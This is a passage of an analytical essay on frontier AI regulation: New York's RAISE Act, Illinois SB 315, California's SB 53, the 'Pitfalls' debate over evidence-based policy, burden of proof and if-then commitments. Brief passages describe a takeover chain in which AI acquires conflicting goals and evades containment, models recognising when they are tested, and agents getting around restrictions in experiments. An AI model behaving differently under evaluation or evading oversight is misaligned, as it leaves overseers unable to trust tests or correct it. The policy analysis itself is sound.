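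New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page replaces the original article with a new one. Most of the changes bring the act into line with California's law, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. New York's law will be stricter in some ways, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and requiring large ones to register with the state's financial regulator every two years.

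Illinois went further when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making it the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). According to another law firm's summary, DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty to have a safety framework also starts in 2028, and only the whistleblower and state disclosure rules start in 2027. The auditors will check whether a developer complies with the law, which is narrower than the independent assessment of a system's risks that Casper and colleagues proposed.

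Congress has still not passed an equivalent law. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, which undercut a proposed rule on reporting models and computing power. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported. By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict, so Congress could end California's reporting system before it has produced much evidence.

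The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with a code of practice on how developers can comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but not the duties for general-purpose models. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Britain still has no dedicated AI statute.

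### Too heavy or too light

Companies may object that fifteen sets of duties are too much. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules are generally much lighter than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding practices, such as risk assessments. They do not estimate what the whole list would cost. Hochul thought the first RAISE Act would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California avoided much of this problem by exempting smaller companies from most duties, and a California State Assembly committee called SB 53 a "light-touch approach".

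The drawback of the reply about existing commitments is that if companies already do what a rule requires, complying is easy but the government learns little. The rule helps mainly by getting more information from companies that disclose less than others, and by making reports comparable. California's legislators gave roughly this reason when they found that some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent or insufficient.

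Others fear that reporting rules will lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, and that a democratic society should not need protection from information about what it consumes. Food labelling in the United States was followed by a heavier rule that few people would call an abuse of labelling. Manufacturers had to list trans fat from 2006, and in 2015 the Food and Drug Administration ruled that its main artificial source was no longer generally recognised as safe.

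Illinois fits their answer less well. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a step from transparency to independent verification. Pritzker signed it six months after SB 53 took effect, and California's first summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027. Legislators therefore passed a heavier rule before most of the evidence from the lighter one was available. An audit is still process regulation, but companies were right to expect the rules to grow.

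The opposite worry is that the rules will produce paperwork and little else. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, give it some support, which is notable because Casper is also the first author of *Pitfalls*. They studied AI systems that companies use internally, for example to write code or do research. These systems may have fewer safeguards than public ones and more access to the company's own infrastructure, and outsiders cannot see them at all. Kwon and Casper found three gaps in the EU's rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal law:

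- **Scope.** SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. The same phrase appears in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*.
- **Timing.** A company may assess a model in January and then retrain it and connect it to new tools every day in February. It decides for itself when these changes add up to something it has to disclose.
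- **Information.** California and New York receive confidential summaries of internal risks, usually every quarter, but not the test data behind them, and have no independent way to check them. The federal bill would let officials demand code and model weights, but they would first need to know which company to ask.

This weakens the 7D effect where it may matter most. SB 53 also exempts the internal summaries and incident reports from public records requests, so the public will see only anonymised totals of incidents. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring the underlying test data, and basing duties on what a system does inside the company rather than on whether the company calls it research. Both changes would produce better evidence but add to the burden on companies.

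Weak rules could even do harm. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model one company that creates a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. Each can pay to make the product safer, at a cost that rises with the square of the safety it adds. The companies share the revenue, which rises with the product's safety.

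In the simplest example, all costs and revenues have a weight of 1. If the companies split the revenue equally, the creator earns ½(a + b) − a² and the adapter earns ½(a + b) − b², where a and b are the safety each adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5, and earns 0.1875. Suppose a regulator requires the adapter's product to have a safety of at least 0.49. The creator can then add nothing, because the adapter must make up the difference. Safety falls to 0.49, the creator's profit rises to 0.245, and the adapter's drops to almost nothing. By the same formulas, a minimum of 0.4 would reduce safety to 0.4.

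Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum has this effect whenever costs take this form and both companies get a share of the revenue. Well-placed rules can have the opposite effect. If the creator must reach 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles and both companies earn 0.25. Each gains because it can now rely on the other to do its part.

The model is purely theoretical and makes the strong assumptions that everyone can measure safety, nobody evades the rules, and customers pay more for safer products. It also concerns minimum safety standards, so it does not show that duties to test or report would backfire. The result counts more against proposals like Casado's to regulate only the uses of AI than against the state laws, which apply to the companies that create frontier models.

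## Responses to the paper and the disagreements that remain

The seventeen researchers whom Casper and colleagues criticised most sharply now recommend several of the same rules. In July 2025 they and three new co-authors published their follow-up to "A Path" in *Science*. They dropped the sentence in which they had called for a high evidentiary standard before highly committal policy, and argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence.

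They also accept that people have at times used evidence-based policy to justify inaction, and they mention tobacco and fossil fuels. They cite Casper and colleagues for a slightly different claim, that such policy has sometimes led to bad outcomes for society.

| Subject | "A Path" (2024) | *Science* article (2025) | The fifteen objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | In favour, with no stated role for regulators | Incentives for developers to test and to work with outsiders | Required, including an independent assessment |
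| Disclosure | Requirements would help, but who must disclose what is left open | Required of major companies, to the public as well as to governments | Required, with redacted copies for the public |
| Harm after release | Monitoring and reports of adverse events | More of both, though standards for who reports what do not yet exist | Required reports on use and on serious incidents |
| Registration of models | "Might improve transparency" | Not mentioned | Required, even for unreleased systems |

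The *Science* article goes further than its critics on legal protection for researchers. To find out how someone could misuse a model, researchers often have to get around its safeguards, which many companies' terms of service forbid. The article proposes that the law protect researchers who do this in good faith, whereas Casper and colleagues would only require developers to document whether they offer such protection. But the article does not propose protection for whistleblowers or a power for courts to compare companies' records.

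There is no direct evidence that the criticism influenced the new article. "A Path" already favoured transparency, and Bommasani and Song had discussed these questions with Casper and colleagues before "Pitfalls" came out. The new article does address the complaint about undisclosed ties by listing industry roles for many of its authors, including four whom the critics had not named: Sanjeev Arora (Meta), Yejin Choi (Nvidia), Sanmi Koyejo (Virtue AI) and Dawn Song (Oasis Labs and Virtue AI). Some of these roles may have begun after "A Path" came out.

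### The California report

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he promised a study, which Fei-Fei Li and two others went on to lead. It appeared in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), and it cites "Pitfalls" in support of "evidence-generating policy", such as public disclosure and incident reports. The three people who joined the *Science* article all had leading roles in the California report, so the two documents are closer to one group's view than to two independent endorsements.

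The report by Bommasani and colleagues defines evidence broadly, including simulations, adversarial tests, historical comparisons and theory as well as observed harm. They point out that people can reliably predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. Under this definition, a government could act when a test reveals a dangerous capability, before anyone has misused it, which answers part of Lofgren's objection to SB 1047.

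A broad definition also makes the label "evidence-based" less informative, because almost anyone can claim it. Tran and colleagues note that the Biden administration told federal agencies in 2021 to follow the best available science. The Trump administration withdrew that memorandum four years later and issued its own order on "gold standard science".

The California report uses tobacco and energy to argue for independent checks as well as disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues write that weak federal rules on cigarettes overrode stronger efforts by the states, which is relevant now that the White House wants Congress to override state AI laws. In 1968, a study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute warned that carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. An engineer later told the institute's own task force that climate change could halt economic growth, and six months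 after that, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the risks. Outside assessors might have exposed the difference between what the institute had been told and what it published.

The energy case has also been used to defend basing policy on forecasts. Exxon's researchers predicted later warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, so a government that waited for observed damage would have ignored good evidence. The comparison is weaker for AI, because AI forecasts have no equivalent of the well-understood physics behind climate models.

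Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the motives of tobacco or oil companies to AI companies. Some commenters on a draft still objected to the comparison because AI companies already publish safety reports and let outsiders test their models.

One of the report's cases is the internet. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a worm that infected 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day. Researchers had warned about weak security long before, but the internet's designers had built it for a small group of people who trusted one another, and its flaws persisted as it spread. Casado cites worms as a new risk that justified new policy once it had appeared. Bommasani and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson, that the best opportunity to fix the design may have passed by the time a worm proves the danger. They do not show that an early security mandate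 would have worked, or that the internet would have grown as quickly under one.

Researchers also disagree about how incident reporting should work. Casper and colleagues want rules that don't presuppose which risks are real. Bommasani and colleagues would start with a short, tightly defined list of harms and extend it later, because broad criteria in other fields have sometimes produced so many reports that the useful ones were hard to find. A short list would make reports more consistent, but officials would hear least about harms nobody had anticipated. Voluntary reports from users, which the California report also recommends, would fill some of that gap.

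### Few direct critics

Casper and colleagues presented their paper in April 2025 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Published rebuttals are hard to find. Most of the opposition comes from people arguing about AI regulation in general, and several of those who cite the paper agree with much of it.

Hiscott, writing in the online magazine AI Frontiers, openly supports the paper and adds two pieces of evidence to the argument about industry influence. The first is a 2024 finding that papers written only by industry researchers are about 73% more likely to be highly cited than papers written only by academics, which shows influence but not bias. The second is a report that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned model to a public benchmark instead of the version it released. If true, this is more worrying, because benchmark scores are among the few figures outsiders can compare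 across companies.

Bommasani, the lead author of "A Path", offers a more ambitious response in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). He argues that the field of AI has many ways to generate evidence and a few to summarise it, but no established way for scientists to work out what they agree on. He wants the NeurIPS conference to try to provide one. It could set up a standing working group, create a track for policy papers, and hold debates with surveys of researchers before and after. His suggested topics include which safety tests deserve trust and how to set the thresholds that determine which models a law covers.

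Bommasani's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors reach agreement through discussion rather than votes and describe their uncertainty in standard terms where they cannot agree. He acknowledges that a panel seeking consensus tends to favour outcomes it can estimate numerically, and so may leave out or play down extreme possibilities, which are the risks AI experts disagree on most.

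He cites Casper and colleagues' point that the AI industry has "clear self-interests" in policy, and he notes that NeurIPS depends heavily on the industry's money. He thinks the conference can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in paper review. That seems optimistic, because a reviewer with a conflict can pass the paper to someone else, while the conference would still depend on its sponsors' money when deciding which safety tests they should have to pass.

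Politicians might also ignore a scientific consensus. Tran and colleagues cite a study of the research used by US congressional committees and think tanks, in which only 5% of the papers were cited by both political sides.

### How much evidence a restriction needs

Nearly everyone in this debate now supports some rules that produce evidence. They disagree more about substantive regulation, such as a ban on releasing a model. Casper and colleagues do not say how much evidence would justify such a ban.

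Suppose a danger would cause society a loss of L if it were real, and a restriction costing C would prevent a share e of that loss. The restriction is worth having if the probability that the danger is real is greater than C/(eL). The 10% threshold in the earlier example assumed that the restriction works perfectly. If it prevents only half the loss, the threshold rises to 20%. If it prevents only a twentieth, it costs more than it saves even if the danger is certain to be real.

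So evidence about the remedy can matter as much as evidence about the risk. Lofgren and Eshoo argued that Californians could download a dangerous model from another state, which amounts to claiming that e was small. Relatedly, the *Science* article recommends stronger defences outside AI, such as controls on the materials needed for biological weapons, which would also work against attackers who don't use AI.

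The formula also explains why sceptics distrust arguments about extinction. If L is enormous, even a tiny probability justifies almost any restriction, and nobody can check the probability. *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, written by Daniel Castro for the Center for Data Innovation in September 2026, is a good current statement of this view. Castro was responding to a resignation at Anthropic and to a colleague's personal estimate that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. He writes that "a frightening scenario is not evidence that the scenario is likely" and, like Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that such a number has no sound basis.

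Castro breaks the scenario into steps. An AI system must become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with ours, and gain enough autonomy and resources. People must then fail to detect or contain it, and it must overcome any remaining obstacles. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this sequence in controlled settings, he says, but there is little evidence that all of it will happen.

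However, a long chain does not necessarily make the outcome improbable. If each of the five steps has a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole chain has about a 3% chance. At 80% each, it has about a 33% chance. Castro is right that nobody has measured these probabilities, but that is also a reason not to assume they are low.

He compares AI with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists could answer that fear, since cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions throughout the Earth's history without destroying it. There is no similar natural experiment for AI.

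Castro's better argument is that slowing AI down could itself be dangerous. More capable models may help researchers find software vulnerabilities, test safeguards and understand how AI systems work. A restriction would delay those benefits too, so some safety would be lost. He still wants serious investment in testing, monitoring and security, and does not oppose all precautions.

### Who has to prove what

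When the evidence about a model's safety is inconclusive, whether a company may release it depends on who has the burden of proof. The company may release the model if the government has to show that it is dangerous, but not if the company has to show that it is safe.

Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade the person who decides. The fifteen objectives mostly give developers the first duty. A company would have to test its model and report the results, but the government would still have to make the case for banning the model. This proposal is more modest than the comparison with tobacco might suggest, and someone who thinks AI is probably safe could accept it.

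In the United States, regulators evaluate a pesticide's toxicity and environmental effects, and they can review the pesticide again as science changes. Bommasani and colleagues observe that the system also allows conditional approvals and emergency exemptions, so regulators can demand strong proof without stopping all use. But regulators know roughly what to measure in a pesticide, while the tests for AI are much less mature.

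Sceptics generally put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum with a clarification from January 2026, disputes the idea of an "evidence dilemma". Its author argues that evidence should withstand scrutiny and replication, and that existential risk from AI is "an extraordinary claim requiring extraordinary evidence". The author would still include hypothetical AI threats in general emergency planning, as Finland does with other threats to its critical services, because doing so costs little.

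A commenter replied that keeping the status quo is also a decision, and that a government without good evidence has to make it under the same uncertainty. The author answered that the real alternative to spending on AI risk is spending on a cause with better evidence. That answer is reasonable for a charity with a fixed budget, but weaker for a legislature, which can require companies to audit their models without taking money from a health programme.

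The commenter's point does not show that governments should restrict AI, either. Among rough estimates for many possible disasters, the most alarming is likely to be too high, because errors helped put it at the top. A careful government would reduce such estimates before acting on them. How far to reduce them is a matter of judgement, and ignoring them until there is replicated evidence amounts to reducing them to zero.

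### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a decision made in advance to take a stated measure if a stated capability or harm appears. Both it and the blueprint in "A Path" look like compromises between people who disagree about the risks. In autumn 2024, the AI policy publication Transformer pointed out that the blueprint closely resembled commitments AI companies were already adopting.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, gives one example. If a model could stand in for an expert adviser on biological or chemical weapons, its developer would have to prevent even determined users from getting such advice and protect the model against theft. Until then the company would only need a plan and regular tests, so someone who thinks the danger is imaginary should expect the commitment to cost little.

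Transformer describes three ways to write and enforce if-then commitments: companies make voluntary promises, governments require companies to write commitments and keep them, or governments write the commitments themselves. It prefers the second, because companies under competitive pressure may break voluntary promises and nobody yet knows enough to set the details in law. California's SB 53 later took roughly this approach. Under both, a company can weaken its commitment by choosing an undemanding trigger or a mild response.

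The argument about evidence also arises in deciding whether the condition has been met. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed. Bommasani and colleagues cite this as an example of growing evidence of risk, but it also shows that a decision can depend on the burden of proof. Had Anthropic required proof that the model was dangerous, the same tests might have led it to release the model without the safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues also report new evidence that models can often tell when someone is testing them, in which case a test may understate what a model would do in ordinary use.

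If-then commitments suit some harms better than others. A test can show that a model's knowledge of weapons has passed a set threshold, but discrimination in hiring may build up across thousands of ordinary decisions with no clear point at which a rule would take effect. The *Science* paper recommends more work on if-then rules and leaves the details to later research. These commitments therefore narrow the disagreement without settling it, and they work best if the parties also agree on who runs the tests and what happens when the result is unclear.

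### What changed in 2026

In 2024 critics of SB 1047 could fairly say there was little evidence of the harms it described, but that is no longer true of cyberattacks. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. In April the best model had only just beaten the institute's small and weakly defended network.

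The institute ran the tests with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access. The results are strong evidence of capability, but they do not show how often criminals would succeed against a real company. Defenders can use the same capability to find weaknesses first, which supports Castro's argument for continued progress. Castro accepts that models can find and exploit vulnerabilities, and that AI agents have found ways around restrictions in controlled experiments, so he wants a national programme of cyber defence.

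The tests also support the first of the fifteen objectives, a government institute that evaluates AI systems. But Britain obtained this evidence without a dedicated AI statute, so governments do not always need to compel companies to cooperate. Companies that cooperate voluntarily can stop, however, and the British evidence is of little use for judging companies that never cooperated.

The industry's position has changed as well. According to the Center for Data Innovation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to "pace the frontier" in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk expressed support for slower development. In November Amodei, who opposes a general pause, set out legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies,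 all of which would gather evidence. He also proposed that the government be able to block risky training, and that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

This fits poorly with the idea that the industry asks for more proof to avoid rules. The proposal may still be self-interested, since rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

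A power to block training would also need a different kind of evidence from a power to withdraw a product. Officials would have to decide before the model existed, so they could not test it and would have to rely on results from earlier models, the developer's plans and forecasts of what more training would add. They could almost never use the power if the law required proof that the new model would be dangerous, but they could stop almost any large training run if it required only a plausible concern. Amodei's waiting period is easier to justify on limited evidence because the delay has a known length and evaluators could examine the stronger model before it helps to build another.
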